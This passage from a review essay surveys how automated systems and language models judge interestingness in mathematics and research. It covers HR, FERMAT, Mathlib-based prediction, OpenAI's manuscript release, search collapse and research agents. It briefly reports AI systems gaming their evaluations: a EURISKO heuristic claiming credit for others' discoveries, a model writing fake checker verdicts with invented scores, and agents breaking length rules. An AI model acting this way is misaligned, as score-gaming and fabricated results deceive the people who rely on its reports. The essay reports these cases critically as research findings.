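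Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also revise its heuristics, and it scored each one on the discoveries it had helped to make. In a clear case of Goodhart's law, one heuristic earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the credits whenever another heuristic found something valuable. In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown added another explanation for AM's early success. AM stored its concepts as Lisp programs, and many basic mathematical ideas can be written very briefly in Lisp, so a small change to one concept's program often produced another mathematical idea. As the programs grew longer, useful changes became rare.

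HR, a program that Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh described in 2000, used only a small set of production rules to make new concepts from old ones. Suppose it starts with multiplication. One rule turns "x times z is y" into "some z exists for which x times z is y", which means that x divides y. A second rule counts the numbers that divide y. A third fixes that count at two, which gives the prime numbers. HR also produced the refactorable numbers, whose number of divisors is itself one of the divisors. For example, 9 is refactorable because it has three divisors (1, 3 and 9) and 3 is one of them. Two mathematicians had already defined these numbers in 1990.

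HR used simple formulas to choose which concepts to develop. Tsoukalas and colleagues rebuilt five of these formulas. Here is how three of the five score two concepts, assuming the program starts with multiplication and knows only the numbers 1 to 10.

| Measure | Formula | Prime numbers | Numbers that divide themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Share of known cases that fit | 0.4 | 1 |
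| Comprehensibility | 1 / steps needed to build the concept | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Parsimony | 1 / number of inputs | 1 | 1 |

Every whole number from 1 to 10 divides itself, so the second concept is useless, yet it scores at least as well as the primes on all three measures. The other two measures are novelty, which is whether existing concepts already pick out the same examples, and productivity, which is how many later concepts build on a given concept. Productivity is the closest to what a search for stepping stones needs, but the program can't measure it in advance.

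Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Matter of Interest* that large sets of hand-written heuristics helped early systems get started but made them hard to scale up or adapt to new fields. For each new field, someone who already understood it would have had to write more heuristics.

### Evolving the measure

Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to get a program to find the measure. Their environment, FERMAT, extends HR's approach with nine rules for making definitions, four for making conjectures, and an automatic theorem prover. The search for a measure works like this:

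1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads some of the best scoring formulas so far, written as short Python programs, and writes new ones.
2. Each formula guides several runs of FERMAT, steering it towards the concepts that the formula rates highly.
3. The formula's fitness is the average number of items that these runs reach on a fixed list of known mathematics.
4. The formulas that do best become the parents of the next ones.

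A version called EvoAbstract also has a language model pick out useful pieces of successful formulas and store them in a library for reuse.

The list for number theory had 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. The list for a finite field, a number system with 27 elements, had 67. The table gives the average number of listed items reached in a 60-second run with each measure.

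| Measure | Starting from zero, "next number" and equality | Starting from arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's five measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| HR's comprehensibility alone | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Formulas GPT-4o wrote in one attempt | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Evolved, without the library | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved, with the library | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

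Evolution clearly helped, while the library made no consistent difference. From the barest starting point, the runs reached addition, multiplication and divisibility. Starting from arithmetic, they also reached powers and prime numbers. The formulas GPT-4o wrote in one attempt did little better than chance, partly because they tended to overrate concepts present from the start. The best evolved formulas had a similar fault. They rated equality so highly that they filled the theory with redundant statements.

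The fitness score rewards only rediscovery, so a formula would have earned nothing if a run had found a beautiful concept that the textbook leaves out. Gangloff describes this kind of measure as one that a system learns from its own exploration, independently of what people select, but the textbook's contents already reflect a lot of human selection. The formulas were also evolved and tested on the same 180 items, so their scores may partly reflect a good fit to that list. A stronger test would evolve a measure on number theory and see what concepts it led to in a field not used to evolve it.

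### Rating the same problems

A language model can judge a problem directly, without a formula, as in OMNI. Mishra and colleagues compared such judgements with people's. They used a crowdsourcing site to recruit 63 people who had studied some mathematics at university, and had each rate ten problems for interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. The study's 18 problems came mostly from American school competitions, or were altered versions of competition problems. The researchers excluded anyone who gave a control problem, the sum of 28 and 13, more than 90 for interest. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

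The models' average ratings predicted people's average ratings well, accounting for between 48 and 78 per cent of the variation from problem to problem. When the researchers split the people into two halves, each half's averages accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in the other's, so the best models matched people about as closely as the two halves matched each other.

The averages hide how much people disagree. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model rates it 50 three times. The averages match, but the model's ratings would have to move by 20 points on average to match the people's. By this measure, the two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. GPT-5 was 21.2 points from the human ratings, and most of the other models were between 15 and 22. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, came closest at 12.4. This may be because a less consistent model spreads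 its answers more widely whatever it is rating, rather than because its taste is more human. Pooling the ratings of four models reduced the distance to 9.1, which seems a better remedy than asking one model to pretend to be many people.

The models' interest ratings were also closely related to their difficulty ratings. Difficulty ratings accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in a typical person's interest ratings, but 90 per cent or more for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models may have been rating difficulty even when asked to rate interest.

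In a separate survey, 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated how much various qualities, such as a simple and elegant statement, make a problem interesting. Their answers to each question ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models, asked 50 times, used only one or two of the available answers.

The most worrying result for an open-ended system is that models were poor at predicting how interesting people would find problems written by models. Three models wrote 90 competition problems, and the researchers discarded the invalid ones by hand. People who didn't know where the problems came from found them fairly interesting, with average ratings of around 60 out of 100 and no significant difference between the three models. But when the twelve models judged these problems, even the best one's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's,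 which corresponds to about 11 per cent of the variation and could be due to chance. Models that had agreed with people about human-written problems did no better than the others. The sample was small and the mathematics was at school level, but a system that generates its own problems needs a judge that works on this kind of material.

### What mathematicians single out

Asking people for ratings is slow, and few professional mathematicians would rate thousands of theorems. Gangloff, in a preprint dated November 2026, uses choices that mathematicians have already made. The main source is Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean, where people single out theorems in at least three ways:

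- **Marked.** Contributors list the main results of each file at its top. They have marked 3,205 theorems like this.
- **Listed.** Four lists kept alongside the library link to notable theorems. One of them is a well-known list of 100 theorems.
- **Named.** A note in the code calls the theorem by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". There are 1,684 of these.

The groups overlap little. For any two groups, between 3 and 10 per cent of the theorems that are in at least one of them are in both.

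Gangloff describes each theorem by features that a program can compute as soon as someone has proved it. These include features of the statement, such as its length and how surprising it is as measured by a language model, and features of the proof, such as its length, how many layers of earlier results it rests on, and how many branches of mathematics those results come from. A statistical model learns one weight per feature, and a theorem's score is the weighted sum. For comparison, Gangloff asked a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, how significant working mathematicians would consider each result. Gangloff hid the theorems' names from the language models, since a name can reveal that a theorem is famous.

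The measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a theorem people singled out scores higher than one they didn't. Suppose two singled-out theorems score 0.9 and 0.4, and three others score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of a singled-out theorem and another theorem. The singled-out theorem scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

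| What the prediction uses | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Layers of earlier results | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| How much later theorems use it | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| All features available once it is proved | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Language model, shown only the statement | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| All those features and the language model | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

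The features predict better than the language model here, but they include facts about the proof that the model didn't have. When Gangloff gave the model the proof as well, it matched the features on the marked and named theorems and beat them on the listed ones. Gangloff attributes its advantage on the listed theorems to knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey, since a theorem's statement and proof don't show whether people teach it.

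Later use adds nothing to the prediction once the program has the other features. This helps open-ended systems, which all have to choose before later use is known. But with an AUROC of 0.78, in a library of 10,000 theorems with 100 main results, the average main result would still have nearly 2,200 ordinary theorems ranked above it.

### One taste or many

The three groups seem to share most of their taste. Gangloff fitted one set of weights to all three together and compared it with weights adjusted for each group. For the marked theorems, the shared weights gave an AUROC of 0.758 and the adjusted ones 0.783. Since guessing gives 0.5, the shared weights kept

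(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 91 per cent

of the signal. For the listed and named theorems, they kept 99 and 98 per cent. The shared weights favour a theorem that is new compared with earlier ones, and whose proof is long for its statement and draws on a deep chain of results from several branches.

When Gangloff gave each branch of mathematics its own weights, the predictions got slightly worse. This may be partly because each branch has fewer theorems to learn from. At most, the result shows that branches such as algebra and probability agree about these features, which can't express everything a probabilist might care about.

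Some of the agreement extends to the community around Metamath, another formal library. The weights from Mathlib predicted which Metamath theorems belong to the list of 100 almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). But they wrongly ranked Metamath's named laws, such as the commutative law, below ordinary results. These laws are elementary and have short proofs, but every mathematician uses them.

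Predicting what mathematicians find interesting is harder in ordinary research papers. Gangloff extracted 384,000 results from 20,144 papers posted between 2010 and 2018, and tried to predict which results in each paper its authors had also stated in the introduction. Features of the statement were almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.529. Features of the proof reached 0.626 and the language model 0.669. The figures of about 0.8 therefore apply to Lean's library, where a program can trace everything a proof depends on. Papers leave most of these dependencies unstated. Individual authors also had small preferences, which were stable from one half of their papers to the other.

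Gangloff's test partly addresses whether the language model can identify important results or has only memorised which ones are famous. The model did slightly better on 1,418 papers that appeared after its release than on older papers in the same fields. Its training data couldn't have included discussion of those new results, so memorisation doesn't explain its success. Patterns learned from older mathematics still might explain it, because a new paper's main theorem usually looks like earlier main theorems.

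### Definitions and near-copies

The method did much worse on definitions. Contributors to Mathlib have marked 2,735 of its 43,306 hand-written definitions as main ones. The features available at the start predicted these with an AUROC of 0.609, and the language model scored 0.549, barely better than guessing. Later use predicted them best, at 0.677. Weights learned from theorems hardly worked at all on definitions. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible.

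A definition is therefore much like a stepping stone, because its value is hard to see before somebody uses it. This difficulty matters more for open-ended discovery than the good results on theorems do, because a new definition can open up a field in which nobody has yet stated any theorems. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. That is sensible, but the program would again have more definitions than it can try out.

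The program also struggled to distinguish theorems from close variants. For each of 1,467 singled-out results, a language model wrote dull alternatives, such as a special case or a weaker version, and the program tried to pick out the real one. With all its features, it succeeded in 62 per cent of cases, against 45 per cent for the language-model judge and 26 per cent for guessing. But most of its success came from the text that precedes the theorem in its file, which reveals the answer because people write it to lead up to the theorem they have chosen. Without that text, the program picked the real theorem 33 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for guessing. This small gain didn't carry over to kinds of variant that the program hadn't trained on.

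This weakness matters because an automatic explorer is more likely to have to choose among ten versions of one theorem than between a major theorem and a minor lemma.

The approach also depends on treating selection as a sign of interest. Gangloff acknowledges that people sometimes single out a result because it is useful for teaching, and that the records don't include reasons. Asking experts to rate matched pairs of results would help with this. Mathlib also contains only theorems that somebody thought worth including. Telling a main result from a supporting lemma is easier than finding a worthwhile theorem among all the true statements a machine could generate, and only the test with variants comes near the harder task.

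The judges, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B (which Gangloff used as a check), were also old by late 2026. They are open models from 2024, and newer ones may well judge better. The features would also need checking before a program used them as a target. For example, a theorem stating the thousandth decimal digit of √2 is short, but its proof takes a long calculation. A program rewarded for a high ratio of proof length to statement length could produce such theorems endlessly.

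### The 722 manuscripts

Choosing among machine-made results became a practical problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the manuscripts, which form 372 families, as a broad range of new results. The claimed results include a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science.

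Human judgement came both before and after the model's work, because people chose the problems and OpenAI chose which results to release. OpenAI's team put together sets of unsolved research problems once its models had mastered competition questions, according to Czech broadcaster ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, which draws on the New York Times. The model received about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The prompt told the model to resolve each problem even if it was open, according to thezvi (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*.

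Mathematicians had already shown interest in each open problem by stating it and, in many cases, spending years on it. The release is therefore impressive evidence that a machine can solve hard problems, but hardly any evidence about whether it could have thought of them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that a family of papers can include consequences of its main result, so the secondary papers may come closest to providing that evidence. Somebody could check whether mathematicians find those consequences worth having.

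Lean can help check whether a result is true, but not whether it is important. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version soon after the release, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). By then OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error in one proof, and had revised another fourteen. A Lean check covers only the statement and proof that someone has written in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The team found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem.

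Nobody has the job of deciding which AI-generated results matter. AGMAI, an independent group of nine mathematicians, advises AI companies on releasing results but has no power over their decisions. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, the group stresses human understanding and asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs mathematical tests for AI, relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort open problems into tiers of significance, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026).

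Some mathematicians think counting solved problems is the wrong way to measure progress. Terence Tao said in a lecture three days after the release that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now harming mathematics, as reported in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. In Tao's view, solving problems is a means to broader ends. A hard problem is often valuable because people have to invent new definitions and techniques while trying to solve it, and Gangloff's features and judges were worst at recognising those inventions. Later that month, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss how their field should respond. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends, among other things, that people continue to shape the direction of mathematics.

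## Language models in long searches and in research without a set goal

OpenAI's unreleased model worked on mathematical problems that people had chosen. In a fully open-ended system, a foundation model would also propose the problems, judge the results and build on them, so any bias it had would affect every round. A slight preference for familiar forms does little harm in a single answer, but it could matter a lot after several hundred rounds.

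In these searches, a language model replaces random mutation in the usual loop of varying, judging and keeping artefacts. It reads one or more earlier artefacts, often with their scores, and writes a new version. Its changes usually make sense, but it is less clear whether they keep leading to anything new.

### Three hundred changes to a program

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed the judge to see what the model does by itself. They gave the model a short program for steering an agent around a grid and asked for one changed version. Any valid program it returned became the next parent, and they repeated this for 300 steps.

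They counted the distinct programs and the distinct skeletons, where a skeleton is a program's structure without its details. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same skeleton as "if there is a hazard on the right, do nothing, otherwise turn right".

The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains. In 87 per cent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 skeletons. Many more were possible, since the traditional method, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 143 per chain. In one typical chain, the model spent most of the 300 steps alternating between the same two programs.

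The wording of the instruction made a large difference. These are averages over 30 chains each.

| What the instruction asked for | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| Slight restructuring | 44 | 16 |
| A small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |

Some of the convergence therefore comes from the model following instructions, since a model asked for a small change should make one. The traditional method can replace most of a program in one step, so comparing the two is a bit unfair. But many small changes should add up to a large one, and here they mostly cancelled out. The researchers also couldn't predict which wordings would work, because similar-looking instructions often gave very different results.

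The number of skeletons also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 225 skeletons. Each model had only one chain per instruction, so the ranking is rough. The experiment also used only one tiny programming language and didn't check what the programs did, even though two programs with the same skeleton can behave quite differently.

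Similar things happen with pictures. Gurkan and colleagues cite an experiment by Hintze and others in which models repeatedly turned text into a picture and the picture back into text. Across 700 runs, the pictures converged on 12 visual motifs. The foxes and fishbones that filled some of the model-bred Picbreeder archives may be another example of this convergence.

### Many molecules, few ideas

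A judge might push the model out of such ruts by rewarding better artefacts. In *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied searches with such a judge. The tasks were to design molecules, to write fast code for graphics processors, and to pick a few nodes whose average behaviour tracks that of their whole network.

They distinguish between a candidate, which is one concrete solution, and a principle, which is the design idea that a family of candidates shares. Dozens of programs can differ line by line and still divide up a calculation in the same way. To measure how many principles a search is really using, they calculate

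effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of the best candidates that follow each principle. If 50 molecules divide evenly between two chemical frameworks, the effective number is 2. If 49 of them share one framework, it is only 1.1.

A run counts as strong evidence of collapse if the effective number is low, the best score stops improving with at least 30 per cent of the budget left, and somebody already knows a much better solution. The last condition matters because a search that has found the best answer should narrow.

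Of 161 runs, 55 per cent met all three conditions for collapse and another 23 per cent showed weaker evidence of it. In the molecule task, four recent models began with about 40 effective frameworks among their 50 best candidates and ended with 1.2 to 2.6. A standard measure of chemical difference stayed moderately high throughout, so anyone watching only that measure could have missed how much the search had narrowed. All 20 of these runs finished with scores below 4.3, while the best known molecule scores 4.7.

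The graphics-processor runs suggest how this happens. When a model's first attempt at a new approach beat the current best program, the model wrote dozens more programs of that kind, but when the first attempt was slower, it wrote only a handful more or none. First attempts at the approach human experts use were almost always slower. This is the familiar problem with stepping stones, though Ran and colleagues note that they observed a correlation and didn't test the cause.

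### What happened when researchers tried to fix it

Ran and colleagues tried to counter collapse by adding variety. They made the model's choices more random, sometimes had it ignore the parent molecules, let it search the web and chemical databases, and used two models together. Of 65 molecule runs with measures like these, 54 per cent still showed strong evidence of collapse. The average best score rose from 4.03 to between 4.05 and 4.29, depending on the method.

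They then told the models about a better principle without revealing a solution. When this hint came 40 per cent of the way through the molecule task, DeepSeek's average score rose from 4.00 to 4.70, which matches the score of the best known molecule, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 3.98 to 4.49. GPT-5.4 and Qwen didn't improve.

On the graphics-processor task, telling the models a better strategy from the start improved 14 of 46 runs and worsened 21. A vague warning that the search might have settled too early improved 28 of 48 runs and worsened 12. The models often adopted the recommended strategy but then failed to write a fast program with it.

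One of the search methods, PiEvo, writes down its principles and revises them when results are unexpected. This fails when a bad direction keeps producing the bad results that the principles predict. In one molecule run, 90 per cent of the last 1,000 attempts followed a single strategy that had stopped working. A method that needs unexpected results to revise its principles gets stuck on predictable failures, which is the reverse of the noisy television problem.

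A quality-diversity archive would protect only the neglected approaches that the search has found and that the archive's behaviour description can distinguish.

### Novelty didn't predict success

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, found almost no relationship between the average novelty of candidates and the final score, although the models that produce the most novel candidates should do best if narrowing is the problem. They ran 15 models on eight tasks, such as planning a short route through 60 cities or finding an equation to fit some data, and analysed 72,000 candidates. They measured a candidate's novelty by its distance from the most similar earlier one.

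How often a run beat its own previous best was a much better predictor. This is nearly true by construction, since a run that keeps improving will usually end up higher. More informatively, novelty did make an improvement more likely when the candidates in a generation were close together, but not when they were scattered. The researchers also replaced some proposals from a model that was good at small improvements with proposals from one that was worse at them. Results fell sharply on two of the three tasks they tried.

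This is compatible with the evidence that narrowing is harmful, because the two studies make different comparisons. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compare models with one another, while Ran and colleagues compare each run with a known better solution. A model can beat 14 others by steadily improving one approach and still miss a better solution that requires a different approach.

The tasks also suit refinement, because each has a clear score and, unlike the mazes in the novelty search experiments, none was designed to be deceptive. Most of the models were old by 2026, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and each run lasted only 30 generations. So the result is a good reason not to add novelty for its own sake to an ordinary optimiser, but it is weaker evidence about a search with no goal, where there is no final score to predict.

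### Training a model on its own successes

The model never changes in those searches, but it might get further if it learned from what it found. Ono Filho (2026) tested this in *Moving the Mean Toward the Known Good, Not Beyond It* using bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and have to fit into as few bins as possible. A classic rule called best fit puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it.

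A language model with 8 billion parameters wrote packing rules as short programs, and a checker measured how many more bins each rule used than the theoretical minimum. The model then trained on its best rules and wrote new ones, for five cycles. On kinds of packing problem that it hadn't trained on, its rules used an average of 3.9 per cent more bins than the minimum, compared with 5.6 per cent before this training. But its best rules never got below about 3.1 per cent, the same level as the classic rules.

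In a repeat of the experiment with new random seeds, none of the 432 valid rules from the model trained on its own best rules beat the classic rules. A control model trained on a random sample of its own rules had a worse average, but 14 of its 529 rules beat the classic rules by small margins. One of the untrained model's 147 rules also beat them.

We would expect this result if selecting the best examples mostly teaches a model to repeat the standard answer. The paper is a preprint by one researcher using a small model, and its second version corrected several errors, including an earlier claim that no rule from any model had beaten the classic ones. Larger systems that explore better might well get past this limit, and Ono Filho cites other work in which exploration bonuses helped.

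The same paper describes a problem with showing a model its checker's verdicts. In one test, the program wrote the verdicts into the text the model was continuing. The model began to add fake verdicts with invented scores, about 16 per notebook compared with about three real ones.

### A society of note-writers

*TerraLingua* gives a population of language-model agents a simulated world and lets them pursue what they like. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid. They need food, live for at most 100 time steps, and can reproduce, share or steal energy, and send messages. They can also leave notes that outlive them and that other agents can read and edit. Nobody scores the notes during the run, so what survives and grows depends on the agents' choices.

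The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps.

| Version | Average survival of the population, in steps | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents know only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Longer memory | 755 | 2.8 |
| Longer memory and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents can't see existing notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |

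Agents with the creative prompt wrote a lot, neglected food and reproduction, and soon died out. Asking for more creativity therefore doesn't always fix a search that repeats itself.

Afterwards, a Claude model rated each note's novelty from 0 to 5 against all the earlier notes in the same run. Most notes scored 0, and in the standard version only about 0.4 per cent scored above 3. A note could get a top score for saying something first, even if it wasn't clever. In one run, a note reading "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5.

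The paper's case for open-endedness rests more on lineages, in which one note builds on another. In one lineage, early proposals to cooperate grew into a formal protocol for sharing energy and then a master plan. The longest lineages averaged 175 steps in the standard version and 102 in the version with plentiful food, which the paper treats as evidence of cumulative culture. But the standard populations lived four times as long, so their lineages grew more slowly per time step. If nearly every note scores zero for novelty, a long lineage must consist mainly of minor revisions.

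The notes do show agents building on the work of agents that had died. But much of what they wrote resembles office paperwork, including a "collaboration wiki" and templates for contributions. The agents all used one fairly small model, and Claude models both inferred the lineages and rated the novelty. A reader who didn't know the source of the notes could better judge whether the later ones are more interesting.

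### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners, applies the loop to machine-learning research. As *The AI Scientist* (2024) described the plan, automated reviews would select the best papers for an ever-growing archive, and the system would build on them as human scientists do. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe a later version, which works like this:

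1. A person names a research area. A language model adds ideas to an archive, writing a title for each one, an explanation of why it is interesting and a plan for the experiments.
2. The model searches an academic database and the web, and discards ideas that are too similar to published work.
3. It writes and runs the code, trying many variations and continuing from the best.
4. It writes up the results as a conference paper.
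5. An Automated Reviewer writes five reviews of the paper, and a further review combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

The first judgement of interest comes from the model's own explanation, and the last comes from an automated reviewer that imitates peer review. Yamada and colleagues tested the reviewer on conference papers from 2025, which the model couldn't have seen in training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66 per cent. Human reviewers also scored 66 per cent in an earlier study of how far two committees agree.

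The Automated Reviewer made different errors from human reviewers, however. It accepted 52 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers accepted 17 per cent. It offset this by rejecting far fewer good papers. This leniency would matter in an open-ended loop, because most of what the system generates is likely to be weak, and later papers can build on every weak paper that gets into the archive. It is also a reason for caution about the finding that newer models write better papers, since the same reviewer scored those papers.

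For an outside test, the team submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, so about two out of three typical papers would have been accepted. The team thought none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32 per cent.

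People also chose the most promising outputs at each stage, checking whether the idea suited the workshop, the code worked and the formatting was right. The team replies that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a higher cost. That is true, but someone or something would still have had to pick out those three from the others.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) report a similar success rate for a chain of six language-model agents. Three of their four attempts failed while the agents were building or evaluating the project. The fourth produced a paper for Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors. One recurring fault was that the agents drifted back to the defaults in their training data, which resembles the convergence in the program experiments.

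### An archive with a fixed judge

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, which are easier to test than papers. It keeps a branching archive of agents that rewrite their own code. Whether it keeps an agent depends on the agent's scores on two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Some parts of the search process never change.

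These scores are a sensible choice, because an agent that codes better should also be better at rewriting itself. But the machine is open-ended only in how it finds solutions. It can discover an unexpected way to fix software, and its archive can keep an earlier agent that leads to that discovery, but it has no way to select for some other ability because it is more interesting. An agent that lost a little coding skill while gaining a new ability would get no credit for the gain. Because the test is fixed, the search is also open to Goodhart's law: if agents learn the peculiarities of the two problem sets, their scores become a worse measure of coding skill.

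### Ideas before and after the work

Asking experts about a research idea is much easier than carrying it out. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Interesting Scientific Idea Generation Using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, had more than 100 leaders of research groups rate over 4,400 machine-generated ideas tailored to their own work. They used the ratings to train a program to predict which ideas a scientist would find interesting. But such a program learns which ideas appeal to scientists at first sight, and these may not be the ones that turn out well.

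In Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), researchers in natural language processing reviewed research ideas without knowing whether a model or another expert had written them. They rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the finished work. Scores fell for both human and model ideas, but the model's fell significantly more on novelty, excitement and effectiveness, and its earlier lead disappeared.

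Because people did the work in both groups, poor coding by a model can't explain the difference. The model's ideas had weaknesses that appeared only when someone tried them. The reviewers had missed these weaknesses too, so a model that perfectly imitated their first impressions would have made the same mistake.

### Six days on an open question

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could turn a research question into a good paper. They found two teams with unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each team's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model access, and further credit for running experiments. The original researchers then reviewed its paper as if for the conference.

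Both reviewers rejected the paper, giving it overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They scored originality higher, at 3 and 2 out of 4, but found no clear rationale for the choices of data and experiments, and found that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original teams. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, concluded that the ideas had failed, and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. After that, neither agent fundamentally changed its approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

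The agents also had AI tools review their drafts dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing results, although they needed better experiments or a new direction.

This makes it hard to blame the failure on a lack of taste, if taste means recognising good work. The AI reviewers recognised that the work was bad, and the agents had started from reasonable ideas. The agents lacked the judgement to tell whether a weak result meant a wrong idea or a poor test, and to decide when to start again. They also made more ordinary mistakes, such as misjudging how much time they had and breaking explicit rules about the length of the paper.

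Two papers are too few to establish how often agents fail like this. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and having spent months on the same question, they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these biases and have released the material they can so that other experts can judge. They repeated the test on one of the papers with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, and it failed in nearly all the same ways. This makes it less likely that a fault in the original software caused the failures, but the reviewers may still have been biased.

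The experiment also didn't test the earliest choice, which questions to study, because the human researchers supplied them. Companies still seem to keep that choice for people. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, and that people still set its research priorities. This may reflect a limit of the models or a decision about who should be in charge. To find out which, someone would have to let models choose the questions as well, have people carry out the work, and compare the results with those from questions that experts chose.

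## Whether endless discovery needs a human sense of what is worthwhile

Every artificial system described so far relied on human judgement somewhere, if only in the choice of a reward or a robot's sensors, but that doesn't make the judgement indispensable. The claim that endless discovery needs a human sense of what is worthwhile could mean that without it, discovery would stop, take too many resources, or produce results that nobody wanted.

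### Would discovery stop?

A program can print ever longer lists of telephone numbers forever without human taste. Biological evolution is the standard counterexample to the claim that endless discovery of more substantial things requires it. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, analyse evolution as if a designer had wanted it to produce beneficial intelligence. The only pressure driving the search was to survive and reproduce, which seems unrelated to that aim, yet evolution produced the human mind. Human taste played no part, because there were no humans for nearly all of that time.

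So endless discovery is possible without human taste, but this may not help anyone build a machine that does it. Evolution had a planet and billions of years, so it could succeed even though almost everything it tried was wasted. It also had a severe criterion, since organisms died if they failed to cope with a world that other organisms kept changing. Momennejad and Raileanu add that evolution organised its search around reusable building blocks, which it recombined under constraints. A machine without human taste would still need a criterion for selection and a way to organise its search.

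Taste played some part in evolution too. Peahens' choice of mates shaped peacocks' tails, and bees' choice of flowers shaped petals. But evolution also produced the peahens and bees, which suggests that a process can develop preferences that nobody gave it.

Evolution is also a single example. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if someone could "replay life's tape", human-level intelligence probably wouldn't appear again. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. It comes from experiments on evolving organisms, isolated places such as Australia, and separate lineages that evolved the same feature. There is also a selection effect, because anyone asking the question must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligent life.

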